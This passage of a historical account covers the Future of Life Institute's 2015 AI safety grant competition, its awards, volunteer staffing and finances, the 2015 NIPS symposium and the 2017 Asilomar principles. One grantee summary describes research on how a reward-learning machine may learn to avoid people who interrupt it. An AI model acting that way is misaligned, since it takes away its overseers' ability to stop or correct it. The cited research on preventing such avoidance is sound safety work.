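After Musk's pledge, FLI had $6 million to award to AI researchers but only volunteers to run the competition. It published a request for proposals on 22 January 2015, one week after the pledge, and announced 37 winning teams on 1 July. Tegmark and Aguirre had run similar competitions for physicists at FQxI, and they seem to have reused some of the paperwork. One version of the call, in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, invites applicants to look at projects from "prior Large Grant programs", although FLI had never made a grant.

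### From the call to the June panel

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the initial application was due by 1 March and consisted of a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget of up to 200 words and a CV. Applicants who wanted to start a research centre could write 1,000 words. FLI asked readers to share the call, and Hibbard did so on a mailing list in early February (*Request for proposals*, 2015). *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, also ran a notice.

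About 300 people and research groups applied. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives the number as both "nearly 300" and "over 300". The applications were 500-word summaries, short enough for a small group to sort in the three weeks that FLI had allowed. If two people read each one, the 16 reviewers had fewer than 40 apiece.

FLI limited the competition to research on making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then, but near-term projects qualified if they were likely first steps toward such work. Reviewers rated proposals by expected impact per dollar, and a risky idea could win if its possible benefit was large enough. Lead researchers did not need a degree, post or publications, and FLI offered to find a nonprofit to handle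 the money for anyone without an institution.

The Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals*, a page of answers for applicants, addresses whether a researcher could repackage an existing, fairly mainstream programme to fit the call. FLI called this "fishing for money" and said it would neither fund such proposals nor renew them if it had funded one by mistake. The rule was hard to apply because FLI also wanted specialists in fields such as software verification to use the skills they already had, so a good proposal from one of them would naturally resemble their usual work.

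Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic, joined the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued in the first round for 11 proposals that would probably have failed without him. Ten of them advanced, and four eventually won grants. If that impression is right, about a ninth of all the awards depended on his support.

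FLI planned to invite full proposals from the finalists around 21 March, with a deadline of 17 May. A full proposal could run to 15 pages, plus a detailed budget, a list of the team's other funding and the names of three suggested referees. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and a panel of scientists met in late June to rank the proposals and adjust budgets. Like most scientific funders, FLI protected the reviewers' identities, but it described those in the first round as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors.

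FLI's volunteers had a good deal of help. Daniel Dewey of FHI did much of the administration. Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy reworked about ten budgets to fit the three-year schedule Musk had set. The community foundation that held FLI's donor-advised fund dealt with the universities' grant offices. By FLI's spending figures, peer review cost it at most about $58,000 in 2015.

*Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016) gives 1 September 2015 as the grants' start date. One-year grants ended in August 2016 and longer ones in August 2018. The longer grants were a series of one-year grants, each of which a committee could renew, cut or increase after reading the team's annual report. This let FLI move money towards successful projects, but professors could not be sure of the second year's money. Grantees told Open Philanthropy that this uncertainty made it harder to plan, hire and get their universities'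 approval.

### Why most grants were small

Universities usually add an overhead charge to research grants for buildings and administration, and FLI capped this charge at 15%. A project with $217,000 in direct costs would cost a funder about $250,000 at that rate, compared with about $326,000 at a university that charges 50%. The cap let FLI fund more research with the same money, but it left applicants to sort out the difference with their institutions.

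FLI used the low overhead as an argument for smaller requests. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a write-up by GiveWell, Open Philanthropy's parent organisation, quotes an email that FLI sent to the finalists. FLI expected $250,000 projects to succeed much more often than $500,000 projects, and $100,000 projects more often still. It suggested winning a small grant now and applying for more later, and urged applicants to do whatever they could to lower their budgets.

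Judging by the awards, applicants took the advice. The call for proposals had mentioned $100,000 to $500,000 per project, but the largest project grant was $342,727. Ten of the 32 projects received less than $100,000, and five received within $2,000 of that sum. Seven received exactly $200,000, which suggests a ceiling rather than identical costs.

Applicants asked for $105 million in total, or about $350,000 each. About 12% of applicants succeeded, but they received only 6.4% of the total requested. The average award was $181,000 and the median project grant about $130,000. A few very large requests for research centres may have raised the average request, so the typical winner's budget probably shrank by less than these averages suggest.

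Many of the projects lasted three years on about $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy was surprised by how cheap they were, and estimated that a single graduate student would cost more. A grant of that size could pay for part of someone's time or for workshops, but few professors could build a new line of research on it alone. The small grants also made it more tempting to relabel existing work, because the easiest way to do three years' work on little money is to have most of it under way already.

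### How much FLI awarded

The Future of Life Institute gives the total as $7.1 million in its report for 2015, but the 37 amounts listed there add up to $6,704,830.

| Type of award | Number | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 32 | $4,756,023 |
| Research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 |

The $7.1 million figure most likely describes the money available. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 add up to $7,186,000, which becomes $7.1 million if the last digits are dropped. Peer review cost far too little to explain a gap of about $400,000. FLI's archive page for the programme gives another total, $6.5 million. FLI doesn't explain this figure, but it might reflect projects that the committee cut or did not renew.

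The sum of the listed grants is the best figure for what FLI awarded in July 2015. It also fits the "about $7M" that Tegmark (2015) promised in *And the winners are…*. If this total is right, FLI would have owed its teams about $700,000 at the end of 2017, not the $1.1 million that follows from its own figure, and its reserves would have been about $400,000 larger.

### Who won

The winners were academic computer scientists, people from the small circle around the existential risk organisations, and a few specialists in law, ethics and economics. The first two groups had rarely worked together.

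| Winners' professional home | Awards | Sum | Share | Largest awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI research, mostly at universities | 23 | $3,554,621 | 53.0% | Russell, Berkeley ($342,727); Rossi, Padua ($275,000); Liang, Stanford ($255,160) |
| Existential risk and effective altruist organisations | 8 | $2,445,999 | 36.5% | Bostrom's centre ($1,500,000); Fallenstein, MIRI ($250,000); Evans, FHI ($227,212) |
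| Law, ethics, economics and policy | 6 | $704,210 | 10.5% | Wallach, Yale ($180,000); Roff, Denver ($136,918); Wooldridge, Oxford ($125,000) |

Some awards could fit more than one row. Paul Christiano held his $50,000 grant at Berkeley, but he studied how a system could do what its human operator would have wanted without asking each time, a question about very advanced AI. Wooldridge is a computer scientist, but his project was on a code of ethics.

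Most of the university projects tried to make a weakness of existing AI systems less dangerous. Thomas Dietterich received $200,000 to work on "unknown unknowns", situations that a system's designers never anticipated. His system would detect that something unexpected had happened, rule out unsafe actions and ask a person for help before trying to do its task well. Stefano Ermon at Stanford received $250,000 to work on the calculations a self-driving car might use, for example, to estimate whether a pedestrian will cross. The usual fast methods don't guarantee a limit on their error, and he wanted ones that do.

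Bostrom's centre was a joint project of FHI and CSER, and its $1.5 million grant was the maximum for a centre in one version of the call. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), it would study the strategic consequences of AI systems exceeding human abilities, and which policies could reduce the risk. The University of Oxford claimed that the money would make FHI the world's largest research institute on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI, a field in which its only rivals were MIRI and CSER.

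MIRI's awards were much smaller. The $250,000 would pay for three workshops and several researcher-years over three years, according to Bensinger (2015) in *July 2015 Newsletter*. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) also announced $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI might arrive, partly by comparing the computing power of brains and supercomputers. The project's leader, Grace (2015), wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this grant and $8,700 from FHI would support one part-time researcher until September 2016.

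Among the smaller awards in law and economics, Peter Asaro at the New School in New York ($116,974) studied who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and Michael Webb at Stanford ($76,318) studied the transition to an AI-dependent economy. Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and jobs. These subjects had opened the discussions in Puerto Rico but received a modest share of the money. In its call for proposals, FLI had guessed that about half would go to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education. By subject, the actual shares were roughly 60%, 26%, 7% and 7%, if workshops count as education.

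FLI also funded a direct challenge to MIRI's approach. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA won $196,650 to work on machines that improve themselves through experience. He argued that mathematical proofs about self-improving systems run into Löb's theorem and depend on unrealistic assumptions, "thus not proving much at all". His systems would make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep only those that worked well over time. Krakovna's reader had asked in 2014 whether FLI would work with people who disagreed with MIRI on significant points. Steunebrink was one such person, and his grant was almost four-fifths the size of MIRI's main one.

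FLI announced the winners the week the film *Terminator Genisys* opened. In FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Tegmark warned that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Press coverage was again more sensational. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* had such a headline, though the article itself quoted Tegmark's warning.

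### Advisers among the winners

Russell and Bostrom both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, and their two awards come to $1,842,727, more than a quarter of the total. A later version of Wikipedia's article also lists Rossi as an adviser, though she may have joined the board after winning her grant. Four winners (Russell, Rossi, Dietterich and Bart Selman) had helped with the research priorities on which FLI based the competition. Dewey helped administer the competition while working for FHI, which won the largest award.

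Neither the call nor FLI's answers to applicants contain a conflict-of-interest rule. Applicants had to list their other funding but not their ties to FLI. FLI may have had a private rule, such as requiring reviewers to leave the room when a colleague's proposal came up. But because the reviewers' names are secret, outsiders can't check whether any had links to a winner.

Some overlap between advisers and applicants was unavoidable in so small a field, and barring advisers from applying would have excluded both Russell and Bostrom. But FLI could easily have published a rule that advisers would take no part in judging.

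The best evidence that the competition was fair comes from Open Philanthropy, which saw all the proposals and the panel's written reports. It concluded that the panel had consistently judged proposals on quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field. However, GiveWell disclosed several potential conflicts of interest: one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff, MIRI's executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and a third analyst had run MIRI until shortly before. The disclosure makes the assessment easier to trust, and FLI published no equivalent.

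### Open Philanthropy's praise and complaints

In August 2015 Open Philanthropy praised the review panel and the many strong proposals that FLI had attracted on an unusual subject at short notice. It also welcomed how much the projects differed from one another and from earlier work on AI safety, since nobody could yet know which directions would matter.

Most of its complaints were about haste. FLI had five months from the call to the announcement and had not asked enough people with experience of AI funding to check its plans. Some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible, and others did not know whether or when to negotiate the 15% overhead cap with their universities. FLI had also overestimated the number of strong first-round proposals.

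The pressure to keep budgets low may have done more damage. Researchers had to write up to 15 pages for a grant that FLI hoped would be small, and several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy did not know why, but suspected that part of the reason was the amount of work required for a small grant.

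It offered the same possible explanation for the small amount of work on deep learning. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. Fuxin Li at Georgia Tech received $121,642 for that project, to study when such a network will be wrong. The best-known deep learning researchers had signed FLI's letter, but they could get money elsewhere far more easily than a philosopher could, so the people FLI most needed had less reason than others to fill in a long application for a small grant. Nobody outside the process can test this explanation, because FLI kept the rejected proposals confidential.

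Open Philanthropy had expected more time to review the press release and blamed itself for this misunderstanding about the public announcement. It also considered FLI's complete reliance on volunteers "somewhat risky" and noted that no public relations professional had worked on the grants. FLI staff reviewed this assessment before publication, so its criticisms are probably more reliable than its praise.

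### What the grants produced

In its report for 2016, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 43 "published, peer-reviewed papers" by grantees and 87 workshops that they had organised or attended. The first figure is slightly too high, because the 43 papers listed on FLI's archive page include a MIRI working paper, two preprints and a technical report from 2013, two years before the competition. FLI's list of talks also includes one that Michael Wellman gave in June 2015, before he had officially won his grant. For 2017, FLI reported another 33 papers and 118 conferences and workshops.

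Such counts can't show what the papers were worth or whether they would have appeared anyway. Several did address problems from the research priorities document:

- Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind worked on switching off machines that learn from rewards. Such a machine may learn to avoid the person who keeps interrupting it, because interruptions cost it reward. They described a way to keep the interruptions from affecting what it learns.
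- Russell's group modelled a person and a robot as partners who both want what is best for the person, although only the person knows what that is. The robot then has a reason to watch and learn.
- Percy Liang and his colleagues built a language system that answers only if every rule consistent with its training data gives the same answer.
- MIRI's researchers found a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. FLI expected it to help with reasoning about an AI system's successors, the problem on which MIRI had spent much of 2013.

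The meetings are better evidence that the competition connected the two communities. Six people organised a workshop on reliable machine learning at a leading conference in June 2016. Four of them, Dietterich, Liang, Jacob Steinhardt and Adrian Weller, were university researchers who had won FLI grants, and the other two worked for MIRI. Over 50 people from 25 institutions, including Russell, Rossi, Selman and Dietterich, attended a 22-day series of talks and workshops that MIRI and FHI hosted the same month. Steunebrink went to two of the workshops. MIRI's workshops in 2013 had drawn very few established academics.

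Not all of this was due to the grants, since Rossi, Selman, Russell and Dietterich had already met MIRI's staff in Puerto Rico. But the grants paid for meetings and gave them a reason to report on related work, which probably led them to collaborate sooner.

The most useful evaluation is Open Philanthropy's April 2017 update, but it relies on the judgements of Dewey, who had helped run the competition and then joined Open Philanthropy. He thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they probably would not have happened without the grants. That makes 13 clear successes out of 37, though Dewey had low confidence even in those because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

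Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about many of the other grants. It doubted it would have wanted to fund any of the six policy and strategy projects. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. The money therefore made the most difference among university researchers, whom MIRI and FHI had found hard to reach. About eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without Open Philanthropy's contribution. By their first-year reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

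Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about projects that were presented as AI safety work but continued what the researchers would have done anyway. FLI had tried to exclude such projects in January 2015. Open Philanthropy did not name any or say how many it suspected.

A programme director at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of university computer science, contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter. Russell persuaded the agency to include language similar to FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. The foundation's budget is far larger than FLI's, so this may have been worth more than many of the grants, but Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the competition itself had played any part.

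Several grantees continued related work. Russell and two Berkeley colleagues taught a graduate course on "Human-Compatible AI" in spring 2016. Open Philanthropy later directly funded two of the education projects, a rationality training organisation and its summer programme.

FLI had said it would spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on the areas that proved most promising. When it opened a second competition in December 2017, it said near-term safety research was now more firmly established and asked for work on artificial general intelligence. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* limits the call to technical research and other projects that enable the development of beneficial AI.

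## Volunteers, directors and the first staff

Almost everyone who worked for FLI in 2015 was unpaid, including the people who ran its grants competition. The five founders were its only directors, and a changing group of volunteers helped them. By the end of 2016 FLI also had a news site, a monthly podcast and a few full-time staff, though its tax returns show no wages before 2021.

### The five directors

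Tegmark was president, Chita-Tegmark treasurer and Krakovna secretary from 2014 to 2017, according to ProPublica's summaries of the tax returns. Aguirre and Tallinn were directors with no other office. FLI paid none of them. Tegmark and Aguirre were salaried professors, Krakovna and Chita-Tegmark were graduate students when FLI began, and Tallinn was one of its donors.

The summaries do not show how many hours the directors worked, but full returns do. Intellispect, a website that republishes nonprofits' returns, has the figures for 2021. Tegmark and Aguirre each worked 15 hours a week for FLI that year, Chita-Tegmark 10, and Tallinn and Krakovna one each, which adds up to about one full-time job. Krakovna, at least, probably worked more than an hour a week in the early years, when she was coordinating the volunteers.

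The directors also shaped what FLI talked about. In FLI's year-in-review podcast episode, *FLI 2016* (2016), Chita-Tegmark said that research on how AI affects society needed more social scientists. Tegmark made the same point in his message for that year's annual report.

The president and the treasurer were married, which would worry an auditor because a treasurer's job includes checking how the president spends money. This mattered little while FLI spent almost nothing, but by 2016 it was spending millions of dollars a year. Nothing in the summaries or in Open Philanthropy's reviews suggests that anyone misused the money, and the directors received no salaries, so neither spouse was approving the other's pay.

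That changed after Vitalik Buterin's gift. FLI paid Aguirre $62,118 in 2021, and in 2022 it paid Tegmark $466,421 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827. FLI disclosed the family relationship in its 2024 return, available through Siviq, and said that a subcommittee of independent board members decides pay by comparison with nonprofits of similar size.

### What the volunteers did

In 2014, projects went from the brainstorming meeting to small working groups. This suited work with a clear end, such as the research priorities document, better than ongoing work, such as running a website or a press office.

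FLI singled out one volunteer, Richard Mallah, for praise in 2015. While working full-time at Cambridge Semantics, a software company, he went to nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops and helped organise some of them. FLI credited him with bringing in thousands of supporters for its open letters and with writing its most popular article up to that point, on the year's breakthroughs in AI. He also started a partnership with the IEEE, the large professional body for electrical engineers, and later described his role there as more or less representing FLI's positions on autonomous weapons and long-term AI safety. This seems to have worked well with Mallah, though an organisation has little control over a volunteer who speaks for it.

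By December 2016 Krakovna had taken a job at Google DeepMind, and David Stanley, a postdoctoral researcher in computational neuroscience at Boston University, was coordinating the volunteers. In 2014 most volunteers had come to meetings in Boston, but Stanley described people in many countries who built apps, translated pages or spread FLI's material on social media. Some were programmers or linguists, and their education ranged from a high school diploma to a doctorate.

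The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that Stanley's volunteers worked over 300 hours in 2016 and that he helped get nine of its most popular pages translated into eight languages. Three hundred hours is about two months of work for one full-time employee. If every page was translated into every language, the team produced 72 translations, which could easily have taken most of that time. Stanley's volunteers were therefore useful, but the directors and a few regular helpers must have done far more of FLI's work.

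People also came and went quickly. FLI listed 14 people under "Core Team & Volunteers" in its report for 2015 and 12 in its report for 2016. Only five people are on both lists. Some of the other nine from 2015 may have kept helping, because the lists were incomplete. Marc Warner, for example, worked with CSER on a London event in 2015 but is not on that year's list.

### From volunteers to coordinators

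In August 2015 Open Philanthropy still described FLI as an all-volunteer organisation, but by early 2016 FLI had begun hiring. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support*, written before FLI began its nuclear campaign that April, mentions a recently hired staff member who chose and wrote news stories. This person was one of two covered by that year's communications budget.

Open Philanthropy did not name the two communications staff. Ariel Conn was almost certainly one of them, since she was on the 2015 list and was director of media and communications by the end of 2016. The other may have been Jesse Galef, who had written FLI's newsletters and announcements since 2014, or Tucker Davey, who first appears in the report for 2016.

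| Person | In 2015 | At the end of 2016 | Paid by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Mallah | Volunteer with another full-time job | Director of AI projects | Unclear |
| Ariel Conn | On the team list | Director of media and communications | Almost certainly |
| Lucas Perry | On the team list | Project coordinator, mainly on nuclear weapons | Possibly |
| David Stanley | On the team list | Project and volunteer coordinator | Probably not |
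| Jesse Galef | Wrote newsletters and announcements | No longer on the team list | Unclear |

The titles for 2016 are the ones people used to introduce themselves on the podcast. They suggest a different way of working from the one Krakovna had described. In 2014 a group formed around an idea and could dissolve when the work was finished. In 2016 Mallah was responsible for AI, Conn for the press and the website, Perry for much of the nuclear work and Stanley for the volunteers, and these responsibilities did not depend on a particular project.

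### Who paid the coordinators

FLI's tax returns show no pay for directors and no "other salaries and wages" for any year from 2014 to 2020. Yet in its annual report for 2016, FLI mentioned "a very small group of full-time employees" who oversaw outreach and other projects. The staff could have been volunteers, contractors or employees of another organisation.

Some of the coordinators were volunteers, so a title at FLI does not show that its holder was paid. Stanley called himself a project coordinator, but FLI featured him in its 2016 report as effectively its volunteer of the year, and he had a research post at a university.

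The communications staff can't have been volunteers, because FLI had budgeted $150,000 for them. Its outreach spending in 2016 was enough to cover that sum, and the money seems to have gone through FLI's own accounts. Its tax return for that year shows slightly more spending than its annual report, so there is no sign that the annual report included staff costs paid by another organization.

This leaves two likely arrangements. FLI may have hired people as contractors, whose fees go on a different line of the return from wages. Or another organisation may have legally employed them and charged FLI. The second arrangement better fits FLI's use of the word "employees", but people often use that word loosely for full-time contractors.

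The 2021 return is weak evidence that FLI relied on contractors in 2016. FLI had four employees in 2021 and paid $129,158 in wages to staff other than Aguirre, but it spent $1,469,059 on miscellaneous fees for services. By then, however, it had Buterin's money and a much larger programme, and the fees could have paid for many things besides staff time.

The full tax returns for 2015 to 2017 should show how much FLI spent on fees, which the summaries leave out. They may not name the people it paid, because a nonprofit has to list contractors only if it paid them more than $100,000, and FLI's budget allowed about $75,000 for each member of its communications staff. On current evidence, FLI paid at least two people by 2016, probably as contractors or through another employer, while Stanley and perhaps others were unpaid.

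### The news site and the podcast

FLI turned its website into a news site in 2015, promising "detailed and nuanced reporting" on powerful technologies. That year it spent $87,000, about 3% of its budget, on outreach, mainly for the site. In 2016 FLI doubled its outreach spending and published 115 articles written for the site. It also placed material with The Huffington Post and Futurism, a technology news site.

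FLI claimed to have reached over two million people online in 2016. The total appears to combine 1.3 million video views, half a million visits to its apps and half a million visits to its articles and web pages, so it would count repeat visitors more than once. Much of the audience came through partners. A film about nuclear weapons by the YouTube channel MinutePhysics accounted for nearly all the video views, and FLI built its most successful app with the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose online map shows the effects of nuclear explosions.

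FLI's own introduction to the benefits and risks of AI had received hundreds of thousands of hits. That figure may include some visits from 2015, but the page must still have accounted for a large share of the half million visits. The news articles, which were the reason for hiring staff, probably had a fairly small audience.

Open Philanthropy cared more about improving press coverage of AI than about the size of FLI's audience. It planned to ask within a year whether the coverage was of high quality and whether FLI had become a recognised source on catastrophic risks. Figures for visits and videos do not show either. A news site with few readers could still do a lot of good if they included journalists, but FLI published no figures on who its readers were.

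The podcast began in the autumn of 2016 and came out monthly. For the episode of 30 December, Conn interviewed four of the founders and three other members of the team over a couple of weeks and edited their answers together. This suited an organisation whose directors had other jobs and lived in different places. The podcast also let the founders explain themselves at length without depending on a journalist. Tegmark used an episode in 2017 to discuss his new book, *Life 3.0*, which the Future of Life Institute listed among the year's main events.

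### Whether unpaid work was a good bargain

Tegmark's case for the model was that almost everyone worked for free, so donors could see their money "converted into impact, not administration". FLI reported spending nothing on fundraising in 2015 or 2016, and its tax returns list no professional fundraising fees.

FLI's work cost more than FLI spent, because other institutions covered part of the expense. Universities paid the professors who volunteered for it in the evenings, and FHI and Open Philanthropy lent staff time to the grants competition. A charity without such support could not have copied the model, and FLI could not be sure of having it every year.

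FLI would also have struggled to pay a grants manager at first. At the $75,000 per person it later budgeted for communications staff, the salary would have been almost a quarter of its 2015 spending outside research grants. Musk's gift was for research, so FLI would probably have had to find the money elsewhere. It had created the job by 2023, when a grants manager was among its best-paid staff.

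Open Philanthropy accepted that the all-volunteer model kept expenses low but thought it somewhat risky, citing the lack of a press professional as an example. That lack did little harm. Some headlines were silly, but Open Philanthropy was pleased overall with the publicity. FLI counted over 1,000 articles featuring it or its members in 2015, most of them published before it had any communications staff, and only about 320 that referred to it in 2016. It may have counted differently in the two years, but 2015 also had Musk's gift and the open letters, which were big news that a press officer could not have produced on demand.

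Paying the existing volunteers would have done very little to prevent the competition's problems, which were late planning and unclear messages to applicants. A newly hired administrator would have faced the same short calendar, and Open Philanthropy did not blame the lack of salaries. An experienced grants officer would probably have prevented some of the confusion.

FLI's record-keeping is more likely to have suffered from the model. Its 2015 annual report gives two signature counts for the same letter on autonomous weapons, 21,000 and over 22,000, and a grant total that does not match its list of awards. These small errors did not stop any researcher from being paid, but they made it harder for outsiders to check the claim that so little money went on administration.

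The volunteer model is also relevant to Open Philanthropy's doubt that FLI could recruit staff for a larger nuclear campaign. Volunteers and student organisers could start a campaign, but someone would have to keep it going after they graduated or took other jobs, as Krakovna had done. FLI's *Our people* now lists 34 staff, compared with the "very small group" of 2016, and Mallah is the only early coordinator among them.

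## Meetings and public campaigns, 2015–2017

After Puerto Rico, FLI continued to pay for research, but it also brought together people who disagreed about AI and campaigned on weapons, jobs and nuclear disarmament. Campaigning can make it harder to bring people together, because sceptics are more likely to accept an invitation from a host who seems fair to every side. In July 2015 FLI helped to launch a public call for a weapons ban, and eighteen months later it asked researchers from universities and companies to agree on a set of principles for AI.

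### The NIPS symposium

FLI's largest opportunity to stage a debate in 2015 was the machine learning conference NIPS, held in Montreal in December. There, Michael Osborne, Adrian Weller and Murray Shanahan, academics at British universities, organised *Algorithms Among Us*, a six-hour symposium on how machine learning affects society. Osborne had spoken at FLI's Puerto Rico meeting, which Shanahan had helped to plan, and Weller held an FLI grant.

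FLI was only a co-sponsor of the 2015 NIPS symposium. In *NIPS Symposium 2015*, Conn (2015) thanked Richard Mallah for helping the official organisers set it up, and Krakovna and others from FLI also helped. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor who took part, recalled in *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016) that the conference committee had revived the symposium format for topics of wide interest and picked this proposal as one of three. Speakers could therefore accept without seeming to endorse FLI, which probably helped to attract Andrew Ng of Baidu and Yann LeCun of Facebook, who both thought worries about human-level AI were premature.

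Ng had earlier compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to Krakovna, he now changed the comparison to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He argued that even the best forecasters can't predict anything more than five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Shanahan answered that, if so, nobody can rule out human-level AI in twenty years. This reply undercuts confidence that the danger is remote, but it doesn't show that the danger is near or settle how much work to do on something so uncertain.

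LeCun compared the route to general AI to crossing mountains in fog, where a traveller sees a few peaks and can't tell how many lie behind them. He also saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. Shane Legg of DeepMind called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized", saying the press exaggerated how close the risks were while researchers gave the hard problems too little thought. The problems he named included keeping a system's goals stable and making sure people can interrupt it.

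The sides shifted during the day. Conn (2015) reported in *The AI Wars* that Ng spoke most strongly about unemployment, which he called the biggest challenge. LeCun pointed out that the world had recovered from the job losses caused by the steam engine, and Ng and Erik Brynjolfsson replied that technology now changes much faster. Bostrom, usually the pessimist, observed that aristocrats, children and retired people have often enjoyed life without work. The speakers also disagreed about interpretability, or how well people can understand a system's workings. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, which researchers could get by other means. Percy Liang thought people outside the field would need explanations, and Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft wanted a clearer definition first.

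Ng said he was glad other people were studying the ethics of AI, though he did not want to spend his own time on it. Conn concluded that the panellists disagreed mostly about when to start work on safety, and much less about whether to do it. This is a fair reading of Ng's words, but her article also divided the field into an "AI-safety-research-is-needed camp" and "some stragglers of equally staggering intellect". Conn was running FLI's communications by then or soon afterwards. A guest described as a straggler on a co-sponsor's website could reasonably doubt that FLI was neutral.

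Lawrence wrote that the meeting was warmly received but that the different fields still needed a more constructive debate. A year later, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Krakovna said that sessions at major conferences, which mainstream researchers helped to organise, had been "an integral part of the mainstreaming of the field".

### Working inside the IEEE

Mallah partnered with the IEEE on FLI's behalf, taking part in its work on a report about ethics in autonomous systems. The IEEE, a much larger organisation, ran the process, and FLI was one of the participants.

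The report came out in December 2016, a few days before governments at the United Nations (UN) agreed to take up autonomous weapons formally in 2017. Mallah said that the UN had taken the report "pretty seriously" and that it may have influenced the decision. In its annual report for 2016, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited its 2015 letter on autonomous weapons with contributing to the same decision. Both claims come from FLI, and neither cites a delegate. Diplomats had many other reasons to act, so it is hard to say more than that the report and the letter may have contributed.

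### How the Asilomar principles were agreed

FLI held its second large AI conference, Beneficial AI, in January 2017 at Asilomar on the California coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering, the sort of self-restraint that Tegmark admired. The event began with a two-day workshop for FLI's grant winners, followed by a main conference of two and a half days. FLI counted 146 attendees in its report for 2017 and about 160 in its report for 2016. The larger figure may include people who came only to the workshop.

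FLI wanted to find out whether AI researchers and companies shared a vision for the technology. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), it looked for one in five steps:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and made a long list of opinions on how to manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a draft set of principles.
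3. Before the conference they sent a survey to the attendees, who suggested changes and additions, and they revised the draft heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles. They improved some, added others and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
5. All the attendees then filled in a survey on every version, and FLI kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported.

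Twenty-three principles passed. If all 146 people answered the last survey, a principle needed 132 supporters to pass. FLI's account doesn't include the number of people who answered or the versions that failed.

The 90% threshold applied to each principle separately, so fewer than 90% of attendees may have supported the whole list. If a different tenth of them had objected to each of ten principles, every attendee would have objected to at least one. The rule also favoured mild wording, because the version with the fewest objections was the most likely to pass.

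The principle on weapons, for example, says only that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", whereas FLI and thousands of researchers had demanded a ban in the 2015 letter. Someone who thought that no country could enforce a ban could still vote for the principle.

Another principle, on value alignment, is that designers should make sure the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems match human values for as long as the systems operate. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, explained that she did not expect robots to revolt but did expect them to pursue whatever goal people gave them, so people had to choose it carefully. Francesca Rossi, by then at IBM, thought the principle was too narrow and wanted it to also cover systems that work closely with people.

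A third, called "capability caution", was more contentious. It states that, since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist with a $200,000 FLI grant, signed the principles and said he agreed with this one because, as a scientist, he disliked unjustified assumptions. But it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He called that idea a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI.

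Roman Yampolskiy, a computer security researcher, defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where the default is to assume the worst case. He argued that people who prepare for the worst will still be in good shape if AI turns out weaker than expected. This is true only if preparing takes little away from other work. Weld objected that attention to superintelligence takes attention away from nearer problems. The principle's wording could not settle the disagreement because it does not specify dates or priorities.

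The principles were bolder than the 2015 letter. They mention superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and existential risk by name, which Tegmark thought gave them "real teeth" compared with the letter, and 90% agreement on such language would have been hard to imagine in 2014. However, the principles are not binding, so nobody can be punished for breaking them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* page records 1,200 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 from others. The state of California endorsed the principles in August 2018, according to the institute's timeline.

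### Which companies came

The industry guests were more senior in 2017 than in 2015. Google sent a large group of researchers and its general counsel to Puerto Rico in 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute, the guests at Asilomar in 2017 included Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of its parent company. LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research and is not listed among the Puerto Rico participants, attended and signed the principles. So did Rossi, who had gone to Puerto Rico as a professor in Padua. Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president of IBM Research, also signed and, in an interview with FLI, defended people's right to control their data.

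FLI's report doesn't give the number of the 146 who worked for companies, so only the change in rank is clear. People also signed as individuals, so an IBM vice-president's signature did not commit IBM to anything.

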